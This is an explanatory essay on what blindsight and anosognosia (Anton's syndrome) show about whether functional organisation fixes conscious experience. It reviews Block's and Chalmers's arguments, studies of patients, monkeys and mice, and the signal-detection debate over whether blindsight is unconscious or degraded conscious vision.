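# What blindsight and anosognosia show about whether functional organisation fixes conscious experience

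## What would it mean for functional organisation to fix experience?

In blindsight and anosognosia, what people can do does not match what they believe about their own experience. Blindsight is the ability of some people with damage to primary visual cortex to respond correctly to things they say they do not see. Primary visual cortex is the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Anosognosia is unawareness of one's own deficit after brain injury or disease. In one form, Anton's syndrome, a blind person maintains that they can see. Philosophers have used both conditions to argue about whether the organisation of a person's brain determines what that person experiences.

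The philosopher Ned Block (1995) describes a typical test for blindsight in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. An experimenter flashes a vertical line in the blind part of a patient's visual field and asks what he saw. The patient answers that he saw nothing. The experimenter then tells him to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal, and he guesses vertical. Some patients are reliably right in such guesses.

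H. S., a woman with Anton's syndrome, told her doctor that he was wearing a white coat. He was, but she could not see it; she knew what doctors usually wear. He held a black fan in front of his face and asked whether she saw his eyes, and she said yes. He then opened and shut a pair of scissors, hid them silently under the table and asked what she could see of them. She described handles at the top and a cutting part below, and again said yes when he asked whether she was seeing this. Fiona Macpherson's *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection* (2010) reprints these exchanges from a 1995 clinical report.

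The man with blindsight keeps some of the abilities that vision gives but, if he is right about himself, has lost the experience. H. S. has lost those abilities but is still convinced of being able to see. Both patients bear on the old question of whether two systems that work in the same way, down to a fine level of detail, must have the same experiences. If they must, then functional organisation fixes experience. What the parts of a brain do would determine its experiences, and their material would matter only so far as it lets them do it. How much a patient could tell us about this depends on what "work in the same way" means, and even more on what "must" means.

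### Experience, access and organisation

Experience, or phenomenal consciousness, is what it is like for a subject to be in a state, such as seeing red or feeling pain. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity. He thinks the best anyone can do is point to it with near-synonyms and examples, such as the experiences we have when we see, hear, smell, taste and are in pain.

Block contrasts phenomenal consciousness with access consciousness, which he can define. A state is access conscious if its content is available as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action, and for the rational control of speech. Meeting all three conditions is sufficient but not necessary. Block gives speech the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. He also chooses to make the definition strict enough to exclude a blindsight patient's guess.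 Information about a line in the patient's blind field affects what he says when he is made to choose, but he cannot reason from it until he has heard his own answer and believed it.

Access consciousness is functional by definition, since it consists in what a content can do within a system, but experience is not defined by function. Block assumes that experience is distinct from any functional property, and he acknowledges that this is controversial. A functionalist can accept both definitions and still argue that they pick out the same thing.

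David Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the most exact account of functional organisation in this debate. To specify an organisation is to specify:

- a number of components;
- for each component, a number of possible states;
- the dependency relations, meaning how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs to the system, and how the outputs depend on the previous states of the components.

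The next state of component i is a function Fᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ, input), where s₁ to sₙ are the present states of the n components. The functions Fᵢ, together with a similar one for the outputs, are the organisation. They do not specify what the components are. A physical system realises the organisation if one can divide it into parts whose causal relations match the functions.

Very different things can therefore share the same organisation. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block illustrates this with an AND gate, a device that gives a positive output only when both of its inputs are positive. In an ordinary electrical version, two closed switches power a magnet, which closes a third switch. Block's other version uses two mice and a cat on a leash. The cat pulls hard enough to lift a gate only when it can see both mice, and a third mouse then gets some cheese. The two devices are computationally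 equivalent.

Whether two systems share an organisation also depends on how finely one divides them. In another of Block's examples, two machines each accept two decimal numbers and print their product in decimal. One converts the numbers to binary, multiplies them and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. The machines share an organisation if each is treated as a single box, but not if the steps inside are included. Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two much more complicated systems could agree in all their actual and potential behaviour and still process information differently.

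Chalmers asks for a grain fine enough to determine a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. This condition alone looks a little weak, because the single-box description of a multiplier already determines everything the machine will print. In practice he works at the level of individual neurons, which he thinks is probably fine enough, though he allows that a coarser one might do. A blindsight patient and a sighted person who both answer "vertical" are like the two multipliers, because they match only on that task and at the coarsest grain. Chalmers has a much closer match in mind.

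He also requires that the two systems be in corresponding states at the time. Otherwise a sleeping twin would share a waking twin's organisation but clearly not the waking twin's experiences. Two systems that meet all these conditions are functional isomorphs.

### Three claims of different strength

The word "must" in the original question can mean at least three things, and people who say that organisation fixes experience do not all mean the same one.

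The boldest claim is the identity claim, which says that an experience is a functional property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a toy theory on which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. Only role functionalists hold the identity claim in the sense this debate needs, because they identify pain with the property of being in some state or other that plays this role. Realiser functionalists use the role only to find the state, and identify human pain with whatever neural activity plays it.

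According to the necessity claim, no possible world (a complete way things could have been) contains the organisation without the experience. The identity claim implies this, since nothing can exist without itself, but the necessity claim does not obviously imply identity. In ordinary geometry, a triangle with equal sides must have equal angles, yet one may still want to count having equal sides and having equal angles as two properties.

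The natural-law claim, which is weaker still, is that the organisation always comes with the experience in our world, given its laws. Chalmers defends this as the principle of organisational invariance. He holds that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences, whether it is made of neurons, silicon or water pipes, and that this is a law of nature, like the law of gravity.

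The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* uses Saul Kripke's image of God creating the world to explain physicalism, the view that everything, including consciousness, is physical. The same image helps to distinguish these claims. Suppose God has made every system, with all its parts and their causal relations. If the identity or the necessity claim is true, the experiences already exist. If only the natural-law claim is true, God may still have to lay down a law that ties experience to organisation. A dualist, who thinks that experience is something beyond the physical, can accept such a law.

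A philosophical zombie is a duplicate of a conscious person that has no conscious experience. In some versions it is only a functional duplicate; in others it is also a physical duplicate, atom for atom. Philosophers call the functional version a case of absent qualia, where "qualia" are the felt qualities of experience. (Inverted qualia are a milder possibility, in which a functional duplicate looks at a tomato and has the kind of experience other people have when they look at the sky.) A physical duplicate is also a functional duplicate, so if either kind of zombie is possible, the identity and necessity claims are false.

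The usual argument for the possibility of zombies has two premises. The first is that zombies are conceivable, meaning that nobody can rule them out by reasoning alone, and the second is that whatever is conceivable is possible. Daniel Dennett rejects the first. He thinks that people who claim to conceive of zombies have not imagined the case in enough detail and have tacitly included some difference in function. Others grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. Before the discovery that water is H₂O, nobody could have ruled out by reasoning alone that it was something else, yet if Kripke is right, water could not have been anything else. Perhaps pain is necessarily tied to its functional role in the same way, even though reasoning alone cannot show it.

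So a merely conceivable zombie refutes the identity and necessity claims only with the help of a disputed second premise. The exception is analytic functionalism, which holds that the functional role is part of the meaning of a word like "pain". On that view, we should be able to show by reasoning alone that a zombie is a contradiction, so a zombie that is conceivable in the strict sense would be enough to refute the theory.

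The conceivability of zombies does not count against the natural-law claim. As Chalmers remarks, people can understand the description of a world without relativity, but this does not show that Einstein was wrong about ours. Chalmers is therefore consistent when he finds it obvious that zombies are conceivable but argues that the laws of nature rule out functional isomorphs without experience.

Outlandish examples don't settle the matter either. Block imagined the population of China copying the organisation of a brain by passing messages via satellite, and thought it absurd that such a system would feel anything. Chalmers replies that it seems just as absurd that a mass of 10¹¹ neurons should feel anything, yet it does. Only a case that the laws of nature allow could count against the natural-law claim, and the surest proof that they allow it would be an actual case. An actual case would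 also count against the other two claims, because whatever is actual is also possible. This is why real patients are tempting as evidence.

### What a direct counterexample would need

A direct counterexample would be two systems that have the same fine-grained organisation and are in corresponding states, but have different experiences. One of them might have no experience at all.

No brain-injured patient can form such a pair with a healthy person, or with themselves before the injury, because a lesion destroys components and cuts the dependency relations between them. The patient with blindsight differs from a sighted person in what he can report, how he reasons and what he will do unprompted. H. S. cannot tell whether the man in front of her is wearing glasses. Macpherson, who gives more weight to Anton's syndrome than most philosophers do, says that these patients are neither zombies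 nor in what she calls ersatz states, which have the whole functional role of an experience but none of its felt character. Chalmers's principle does not apply to such cases because the organisation is different, a point he makes about imagined silicon brains that fail to copy the original.

The problem would remain even if lesions were more precise. Suppose an injury removed an experience and left the patient's functional organisation exactly as it was. The patient would still say everything they said before, pass every test and have no complaint to bring to a doctor, because isomorphs in corresponding states give the same reports when they receive the same inputs. Neurologists notice a patient because of something odd in what the patient says or does, and any such oddity is already a difference in organisation.

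In functionalist theories, the role of a state includes its effects on belief, desire and action, and the injury that caused the man's blindsight has broken those connections. Someone defending the counterexample might therefore consider only a part of the system. Perhaps a circuit that registers the direction of lines is intact in him and works just as it does in a sighted person, but without any experience of a line. That would be an interesting finding, but it would show only that the circuit's own organisation is not enough for experience, which few functionalists ever thought it was.

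Patient cases can provide stronger evidence against particular versions of the identity claim. If experience is identical to access consciousness, for instance, neither can occur without the other, so one well-documented patient with visual experience but no access to it would refute the theory. Such a case would not refute the general idea that some kind of organisation fixes experience.

### Less direct uses of the cases

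The remaining arguments use evidence from the patients as one premise and need others to reach their conclusions. Philosophers have made such arguments for three purposes.

Some treat people with these conditions as partial zombies, beings that lack experience in one domain while the corresponding functions stay intact. If a person could lose visual experience and keep the functions of sight, it would seem more plausible that a being could lose all experience and keep all its functions. The difficulty is whether the patients' functions really are intact. Block's clear example of a partial zombie is an imagined "superblindsight" patient who knows without prompting what is in his blind field, and Block says that no such patient seems to exist.

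Others use blindsight as evidence of what experience does. The psychologist Anthony Marcel observed that a thirsty patient would not reach for a glass of water in his blind field. Block allows Marcel some poetic licence, since such patients probably cannot make out a glass. The argument is that the patient neither experiences the glass nor uses the information about it rationally, so experience helps to make information usable. If so, removing experience without replacing it would change how the system functions, and the result would not be a functional duplicate. Block thinks we know too little to say whether something without experience could play the same role.

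Anosognosia, by contrast, is evidence of how wrong people can be about their own experience. Some of the best-known arguments against zombies and absent qualia assume that such error has limits. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that if ersatz states were possible, none of us could know that we have experiences, which we plainly do know. Chalmers's argument from the gradual replacement of neurons with silicon chips assumes that a rational, conscious person could not be utterly mistaken about what they are experiencing. H. S. seems to be mistaken in this way, at least if she has no visual experience when she says that she sees the scissors.

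That "if" is far from certain, and the argument from blindsight depends on a similar assumption. Blindsight is a case of a partial zombie only if we believe the patient who says he sees nothing, while Anton's syndrome is a case of massive error about experience only if we disbelieve the patient who says she sees. Both patients have brain damage and are describing their own minds, so anyone who trusts one report and not the other needs to give a reason.

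## What can people with blindsight do, and what do they report?

Lawrence Weiskrantz, the psychologist who named blindsight, counts ten targets in the primate brain for the nerve fibres that leave the eye (Weiskrantz (1996), *Blindsight revisited*). The largest bundle goes to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, which passes signals on to primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. V1 on each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field. A stroke, head wound or operation that destroys V1 on one side therefore leaves a person with healthy eyes blind in the opposite half of the field, whichever eye they use.

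The remaining fibres are still about five times as numerous as those in the nerve for hearing. Together with some surviving cells in the geniculate nucleus, they give visual signals at least three ways round V1:

- from the retina to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to control eye movements, and then through the thalamus to other visual areas of the cortex;
- from the retina to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, and on to those same areas;
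- from the surviving geniculate cells straight to other visual areas, including V5, which responds to motion.

Researchers have not settled which route matters most, and different abilities may use different ones. The neuroscientist Beatrice de Gelder argues for the route through the colliculus in Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*. Her team asked a patient to press a button whenever a square appeared on his sighted side. He responded faster, and his pupils narrowed, when a grey square appeared on his blind side at the same moment. A purple square had neither effect. The colliculus is supposedly insensitive to the shade of purple used, though later evidence has put this in doubt. Several kinds of brain imaging, summarised in *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke*, point instead to the route from the geniculate nucleus to the motion area.

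A simpler explanation would be that some of V1 has survived. This may be true of one patient, who could detect things he did not see, but only in one small area of his blind field, about one degree across. Weiskrantz doubts that it is true in general, because monkeys keep a good deal of vision after surgeons remove all of V1.

### From Helen to DB

Doctors described something like blindsight in wounded soldiers as early as 1917, but systematic work began with monkeys. In the 1960s Weiskrantz removed V1 from a rhesus monkey called Helen, who still seemed completely blind a year later. His student Nicholas Humphrey knew that her colliculus was intact and that frogs see with the equivalent structure. Humphrey (2025) recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that he sat with her and offered treats for any attempt to use her eyes. Within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple, and within a week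 she would touch a small flashing light. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles and pick up peanuts from the floor.

Helen's vision was still far from normal. Humphrey (1974), in *Vision in a monkey without striate cortex*, concluded that she had kept "ambient" vision, roughly the kind used to get around a place, but had permanently lost "focal" vision, the kind used to examine what is in it. She could not recognise faces or food, according to *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey*. When she was upset or frightened, she stumbled about as if in the dark. Humphrey suspected that she doubted she could see, but he had no way of asking her.

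In 1973 Ernst Pöppel, Richard Held and Douglas Frost asked people with damage to the visual cortex to guess where a light had appeared in the blind part of their visual field and look towards it. Their eyes tended slightly towards the correct place. Werth (2022), in *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing*, describes a later version of the test. A light came on for a tenth of a second at one of five places along a horizontal line, and a sound signalled when the patient should guess. The light had gone before his eyes began to move, so he could not find it by looking around. Where he looked correlated clearly with where the light had been.

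Weiskrantz and his colleagues began testing the patient known as DB in the same year and published the results in 1974. DB had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation to remove a growth. He said he saw nothing in the affected part of his visual field, and he protested when Weiskrantz asked him to guess anyway. Using a method borrowed from work with animals, the experimenters made him choose from a fixed set of options, such as two locations or two colours. Scientific American recounts that he was right much more often than chance would predict, and was astonished to hear it. He could also tell an X from an O, and one line orientation from another.

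Many scientists at first suspected that blindsight patients were detecting light that scattered into the sighted part of their visual field. Researchers can test this using the natural blind spot, which has no receptors because the optic nerve leaves the eye there. If a patient cannot detect a light shone on the blind spot, too little light is scattering to be of use. Weiskrantz reports that blindsight patients reliably detected the same light when it fell on the blind field around that spot.

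### GY, HU and the man in the corridor

The guesses can be very accurate. Werth describes HU, a 34-year-old man who had lost half his visual field in a car accident. After each sound, HU had to say whether a light had appeared in his blind field, and on half of the trials it had. He insisted that he never saw a light, but he was right on 99% of 290 trials.

The experimenters then moved the light unpredictably between the place where HU guessed well and another place in his blind field where he had shown no ability. They asked him to say "no" if he was certain he could not detect it, "weak" if he had the faintest idea that he could, and "good" if he was fairly sure. He never said "good". His answers fitted the location in 61% of 300 trials, and random answers would have fitted in about half. HU was close to perfect at detecting the light but had only a slight sense of when he could detect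 it.

GY, probably the most studied patient, lost V1 on the left side in a road accident when he was eight. Scans showed that the only part still working serves the centre of gaze. When Weiskrantz showed him a light moving along a straight or curved path anywhere in his blind field, GY could copy the path with his hand. He could also name colours there, though he said he had no experience of colour. De Gelder's team found that he could reliably guess the expression on a face but not whose face it was.

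*Blindsight and shape perception* (1998) describes two patients who reached for objects in their blind fields. Both shaped their hands in advance to fit the object's size, shape and orientation, with accuracy well above chance. When they had to pick a letter from six alternatives, they beat chance by much less.

Most of these people could still see in half of the visual field, but TN could see in neither half. Two strokes five weeks apart in 2003 had destroyed V1, first on the left and then on the right, and tests of his conscious vision found none, even with large targets. In *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex* (2008), de Gelder and her colleagues describe filming him in a long corridor strewn with boxes and other obstacles. They had told him that it was empty and that he would not need his cane, and he agreed reluctantly, according to a teaching page from Hanover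 College. A researcher walked behind him in case he fell. TN slipped between a wastepaper basket and the wall, went round a camera tripod and hit nothing.

A filmed walk is harder to score than a series of guesses, because nobody knows how many obstacles a man with no vision at all would avoid by luck. But TN avoided the obstacles even though no one had given him a list of options or told him there was anything to avoid, and the guessing tests do not show that a patient can do this.

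### What the patients say

People with blindsight typically describe their correct answers as "just guessing". After avoiding obstacles in a hallway, TN insisted that he had simply walked along it. He did not know that he had avoided anything and could not explain how he had done it. According to Humphrey, DB did not think of himself as the source of his correct judgements.

In type 1 blindsight, the patient reports no awareness of the stimulus at all, while in type 2 the patient has some feeling that something happened but does not describe it as seeing. The same person can have both. GY said that with a fast or sudden stimulus he did not "see" or "sense" anything but "knew" that there was movement, and in which direction.

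Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied this change in GY by giving him four keys. He used two to indicate which direction a spot had moved, guessing if necessary, and the other two to report whether he had had any experience of the event, however slight. As the experimenters lowered the contrast between the spot and its background, he reported awareness on far fewer trials, but his judgements of direction stayed good. At speeds below about 15 degrees per second, he reported no awareness but still did well. *The Riddoch syndrome* (1998), by other researchers, reports a closer link between his awareness and his accuracy. Researchers still dispute whether patients like GY have faint visual experiences that they do not call seeing.

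Some people with damage to the visual pathway consciously see moving things in a part of the visual field where they cannot see still ones. This is called the Riddoch phenomenon. Some researchers have also called it type 2 blindsight, which makes the literature confusing. Sungkarat, Chaeyklinthes and colleagues (2024), in *Preserved motion perception and the density of cortical projections to V5*, object to this label. They told their 20 patients to press a key only when they perceived movement, so a key press meant conscious detection rather than a guess.

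### Testing animals that cannot report

Helen's case left open whether a monkey without V1 merely sees badly or, like DB, responds to things it does not experience. In the mid-1990s Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig addressed this question with monkeys that had lost V1 on one side only. They first confirmed that the monkeys were excellent at locating patches of light in the affected field. They then used the good field to train the monkeys to respond to a light when one appeared and to press a separate panel when none did. When lights were later shown in the affected field, the monkeys consistently pressed the "no light" panel.

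A follow-up with three monkeys, *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight* (1997), gave a similar result. All three responded to a single bright light in the affected field as if no light had appeared. When a light appeared on each side at once, two of the three ignored the one on the affected side.

Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026) note in *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* that, with identical stimuli, a monkey may score about 50% when it has to judge whether anything is there and over 90% when it has to choose a location. Dim lights in healthy vision do not seem to produce this gap. In *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, Yoshida and Isa (2015) studied two monkeys and found the gap on the damaged side but not for barely visible lights on the healthy side.

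Pressing a panel is not the same as saying "I see nothing". The monkeys had learned that pressing it was rewarded when no light appeared, and critics have argued that poor attention or working memory could also lead them to do so. The experiments do establish that an animal can locate a light accurately and yet classify a trial with a light as blank. The parallel with human patients, who say they saw nothing, makes a lack of experience the natural explanation.

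Sepe and colleagues tested two monkeys only three to four weeks after the operation. They rarely looked towards unexpected targets on the affected side. They moved their eyes to that side more often when the central dot disappeared as the target came on, signalling them to respond, but these movements were usually late or began in the wrong direction. Some visual guidance is apparently available within weeks, although the skill Helen eventually showed took years of practice.

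Researchers can now intervene much more precisely in mice. Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, trained mice to run on a ball towards targets in a virtual arena. There was always a target in the centre. If another appeared on the left or right, the mice earned water by running to it; otherwise, the central target was the correct choice. The mice got more than 95% of these trials right.

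The team then removed V1 on the left by suction. When targets appeared both on the right and in the centre, the mice now mostly ran to the centre and went unrewarded, as though they saw nothing on the right. But when the right-hand target appeared alone, they ran to it more often than they ran right on trials with no target. By the team's criteria, 14 of 16 mice were blind on that side, and 8 of those 14 showed the pattern expected of blindsight.

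To test whether the injury had just made the target less noticeable, the experimenters faded the right-hand target for healthy mice until the mice also ran to the centre. These mice did no better with the faint target alone than with no target, so fading did not reproduce the effect of the injury, at least at the levels the team tried.

The next experiments separated causes that occur together in patients. Losing V1 also kills many cells in the geniculate nucleus, and in one group of human patients the nucleus on the injured side had shrunk by 34% on average. When Bhatla and colleagues destroyed V1 in mice with a toxin that largely spared the nucleus, the mice went on seeing almost normally. When they instead silenced V1 with a drug, mice tested two hours later had lost even the blindsight-like ability. The brain can apparently make up for the loss of V1 if it has some time and enough of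 the geniculate nucleus.

Most surprisingly, silencing the hippocampus on one side produced blindness with the blindsight-like pattern, though the structure is best known for its role in memory. Permanently destroying it had no effect on vision unless the team also destroyed V1. The team concludes that V1 and the hippocampus work in series in a healthy brain, and that the brain can bypass either one after a lasting injury. The evidence from the double injury is thin, since 5 of 7 mice were blind and only 2 of those 5 met the criterion for blindsight.

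The experimenters observed only where the mice ran. They inferred that a mouse that ran to the centre had seen nothing on the right. Every conclusion about conscious vision that rests on this is also an inference, which is why the paper's title includes the word "putatively". The main comparison is also weaker than the one in the best monkey studies, because the right-hand target appears with a competitor in one display and alone in the other. Bhatla and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with identical displays. They also predict that temporarily suppressing the hippocampus on one side in people would take away conscious vision on the other side, and people could report whether it did.

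### The limits of the ability

Not everyone with the injury has blindsight. Weiskrantz wrote in 1996 that only a minority of patients had shown it, while Bhatla and colleagues estimated that about 60% of those who have lost conscious vision have it. The frequency is hard to estimate partly because success depends heavily on the stimulus. Under conditions that suit normal vision, GY did no better than chance at detecting a patch of light that faded in and out. When the experimenters made the change only slightly more abrupt, he was almost perfect.

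Even a perfect score may reflect a very simple ability. A patient who chooses correctly between "vertical" and "horizontal" needs only enough information to separate those two, and might not be able to describe the line without being given the options. Ian Phillips, a philosopher who doubts that blindsight is unconscious perception, collects further evidence of this kind in Phillips and Block's *Debate on Unconscious Perception*. GY and another patient, MS, seemed to detect and locate things only by sharp edges in brightness and sudden changes. GY's sense of motion depended on shifting patterns of brightness, and he did not detect changes in an object's position or shape as such. This need not conflict with his ability to trace a moving light, since the light produces such shifts along its path.

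Colour is a similar case. In an experiment by Stoerig and Cowey, three patients' sensitivity followed the normal pattern across the spectrum but was up to ten times lower than usual. DB, however, lacked colour constancy in his blind field. Colour constancy is what keeps a red apple looking red when one carries it from sunlight into lamplight, even though the light reaching the eye has changed. DB matched coloured stimuli purely by the wavelength of the light. Phillips takes such findings to show that these patients register light without perceiving objects, because on one influential account perception requires constancies. One can reject that account and still accept that blindsight gives much less information than ordinary sight.

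Patients also make little use of their remaining visual abilities. DB guessed only because Weiskrantz pressed him to. TN thinks of himself as blind and still relies on his white cane. De Gelder expects this to continue until TN is convinced that he can see without knowing it.

The table combines results from several patients, and no single person has shown all of them.

| Function in the blind field | State | Evidence |
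|---|---|---|
| Detecting a light, when made to guess | Kept | HU, 99% of 290 trials |
| Following a moving light by hand | Kept | GY |
| Shaping the hand to an object | Kept | Two patients, well above chance |
| Avoiding obstacles | Kept | TN, one filmed walk |
| Guessing facial expressions | Kept | GY |
| Identifying letters | Degraded | Two patients, modestly above chance with six options |
| Sensitivity to coloured light | Degraded | Three patients, up to ten times weaker |
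| Perceiving motion | Degraded | GY, from changes in brightness only |
| Colour constancy | Lost | DB |
| Recognising whose face it is | Lost | GY |
| Using the information unprompted | Mostly lost | DB needed pressing to guess; TN keeps his cane |
| Visual experience | Lost, by the patient's own account | Type 1; in type 2, a feeling that is not one of seeing |

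## Is blindsight unconscious, or is it very poor conscious vision?

The main evidence that people with blindsight have no visual experience in the blind field is that they say so, and most scientists believe them. But a patient might also say he saw nothing because his experience was too faint or too strange for him to count it as seeing. In 1983 Campion, Latto and Smith argued that nobody had ruled this out, so blindsight might be poor conscious vision in people who were reluctant to say they saw anything.

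The same doubt had come up long before. In 1898 Boris Sidis reported that people could identify things by guessing when they were too dim or too far away to make out. He concluded that everyone has a hidden second self that perceives what the waking self misses. Later psychologists argued that his subjects did see the things, but too weakly to say so, and signal detection theory shows how that can happen.

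### How someone can say no and still guess right

Signal detection theory treats seeing a light as a decision based on noisy evidence. On each trial, the observer's visual system produces some amount of evidence, x, for a light, even when there is no light. In the simplest version of the theory, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 0 for blank trials and on d′ for trials with a light. The distance d′ is the observer's sensitivity, or how well they can tell a light from a blank.

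The observer also needs a criterion, k, and says yes whenever x is greater than k. If Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then:

- the hit rate (saying yes to a light) is H = Φ(d′ − k);
- the false alarm rate (saying yes to a blank) is F = Φ(−k).

Experimenters observe H and F and use them to calculate d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z is the inverse of Φ. The usual measure of bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which equals k − d′/2. It is zero when the criterion lies midway between the two curves, and positive when the observer is conservative, meaning reluctant to say yes.

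In a two-alternative forced-choice test, a light appears in one of two intervals or places, and the observer says which. The observer can pick the one with more evidence of a light, and needs no criterion for saying yes. The difference between the two amounts of evidence has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the proportion of correct answers is Φ(d′/√2).

Take an observer with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion 2.33 standard deviations above the noise mean.

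| What the observer does | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes to a light | Φ(1 − 2.33) | 9% |
| Says yes to a blank | Φ(−2.33) | 1% |
| Picks the right interval in forced choice | Φ(1/√2) | 76% |

This observer denies seeing 91 of every 100 lights but is right 76% of the time when forced to choose. If half of the yes/no trials are blanks, 54% of the answers are correct, barely better than chance. The observer's evidence is equally good in both tests, though an experimenter who compared 54% with 76% might think that the observer had information in one that was missing in the other.

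The example is close to a real case. In 1998 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's c was 1.867 in a yes/no test, compared with 1.83 in the example, and that he had almost no bias in forced choice. They noted that a difference this large could make his scores on the two tests look very different, provided that d′ was above about 1.

The theory also covers guesses about what a thing is. A faint line may give a person too little evidence to answer "yes" but enough to favour "vertical" over "horizontal".

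A hit rate, a false alarm rate and a criterion don't show whether an observer experiences anything, since a smoke alarm has all three. A cautious observer with weak conscious vision would deny seeing things and still guess them correctly, so this pattern alone cannot show that vision is unconscious. Phillips and Block call this the problem of the criterion.

### Phillips's case for degraded conscious vision

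Phillips (2021) argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that blindsight patients are like cautious observers. On his view, they have some visual experience whenever they can deliberately tell stimuli apart, but they deny it because they have a very conservative criterion for reporting that they saw something.

Phillips suggests that a patient may experience a region only as standing out from its surroundings, without any definite colour, shape or brightness. He does not think the experience is like ordinary sight through fog. DB could tell an X from an O, but fell to chance when the parts of the figures had matching orientations, and he could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides, so he was probably not seeing shapes at all. GY compared his experience of a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background".

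Phillips thinks this should be the default view because it is simpler. Everyone already accepts that people have conscious visual signals and variable criteria, whereas the usual view of blindsight adds an unconscious signal that can also guide deliberate choices. Simplicity alone should not count for much here, since an injured brain may well work in a more complicated way than a healthy one. Better evidence for his view comes from two predictions that he says the data confirm.

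If patients have weak experiences but use a strict criterion for reporting them, changing the question should lead them to report some of those experiences. Stoerig and Barth flashed a bright white stimulus at many places in GY's blind field. When told to press a key if he saw something, he hardly ever did, except near the centre of gaze, where some of his V1 survives. When told to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of the field. In another experiment, he knew in advance where a black disc would flash. At two of the locations, he was right on 98% and 97% of trials and reported awareness on 65% and 62%, and he said that he was "seeing a lot".

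The other prediction is that reports of awareness should rise and fall with accuracy as long as the criterion stays the same. Morland and colleagues tested seven people who were blind in half of the visual field. Only three could judge the moving stimuli, and only those three reported awareness. The Riddoch syndrome study found much the same pattern across GY's own trials. In most blocks of 50 trials, he either reported some awareness and did well or reported none and did no better than chance. In a cluster of blocks, however, he reported no awareness and still beat chance. Phillips attributes these blocks to a stricter criterion, perhaps because GY was bored, but they are also what we would expect if vision can be unconscious.

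Phillips can explain one result that looks like direct proof of unconscious vision. Persaud and Cowey showed GY a striped patch in the upper or lower part of his blind field and asked him to choose the part where it had *not* appeared. At high contrast he chose the patch's actual location 62% of the time, almost as often as when they asked him to choose it (64%). They reasoned that he would have avoided the location if his information about it had been conscious. Phillips replies that GY may have picked the part with the stronger signal, as usual, and switched to the other part only when he was sure he had seen the patch, which would rarely happen with someone who hardly ever admits to seeing.

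Healthy people are also conservative when detecting a briefly flashed image that another image quickly obscures, and they tend to be more conservative the less sensitive they are. GY is an extreme case but not wholly out of line with them. People may also hesitate to call an experience without objects or colours "seeing". Phillips adds that GY has taken part in experiments since his early twenties and reads the papers about himself, and that much of his importance to science depends on his vision being unconscious. It is possible that this makes GY more cautious, but the suggestion is speculative. It could not explain why monkeys without V1 classify lights as blanks, though Phillips confines his argument to humans.

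### Equal accuracy with unequal awareness

Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau reply in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021). They accept that many patients are aware of some stimuli, especially fast or high-contrast ones. They base their case for unconscious vision on faint stimuli that move slowly or not at all.

Some of their main evidence comes from a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the stimuli in GY's sighted field until he was equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of trials in the sighted field and 3% in the blind field. Tiredness or a cautious personality wouldn't explain this difference, because either would have affected both fields. He was also as willing to bet money on his blind-field answers as on the others, so he was not simply afraid of being wrong. But his bets in the blind field were a poorer guide to which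 answers were correct, so he seems to have known that he was doing well overall without being able to tell which answers were right.

Phillips answers that people can reach the same score in different ways. A colour-blind driver can tell from the position of a traffic light that it means stop, while someone who cannot recognise shapes can tell from its colour. They may be equally accurate despite having different experiences. If GY's experiences differ between the two fields, he may well apply a stricter criterion to the stranger ones.

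Michel and Lau find this ad hoc. GY's reports also changed within the blind field without a matching change in accuracy, as in the four-key experiment. Sometimes they changed when experimenters only moved the stimulus. Phillips would have to say that the same disc looked less visual in one place than in another. Healthy people also find it hard to keep separate criteria for stimuli in different places. And if GY merely had unusual experiences, one might expect him to have learned to monitor them after decades of practice.

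These are fair points, but they do not rule out a difference in experience, because the matching equated only how well GY could tell two stimuli apart in each field. He might still have been worse at detecting them in the blind field. Michel and Lau acknowledge this and turn to an experiment that measured detection.

### Azzopardi and Cowey's test

If caution were the only thing that made GY's yes/no answers worse, the formula above should predict his forced-choice score from his yes/no d′. Azzopardi and Cowey tested this in 1997, using several levels of response to estimate his yes/no sensitivity so that they did not have to assume that the bell curves for lights and blanks were equally wide. The prediction held for healthy people and for GY's sighted field, but he did better in forced choice than predicted for still patterns in his blind field. In *How (not) to underestimate unconscious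 perception*, Michel calls this perhaps the most successful demonstration of unconscious perception so far.

In 1998 they repeated the comparison with still gratings at four levels of contrast and found the gap at every level. The gap disappeared when they used moving bars or clusters of dots. So GY's blindsight for moving things may reflect, as Phillips says, a strict criterion in one test and none in the other. Yoshida and Isa's monkeys, described earlier, showed a gap like the one GY had for still patterns.

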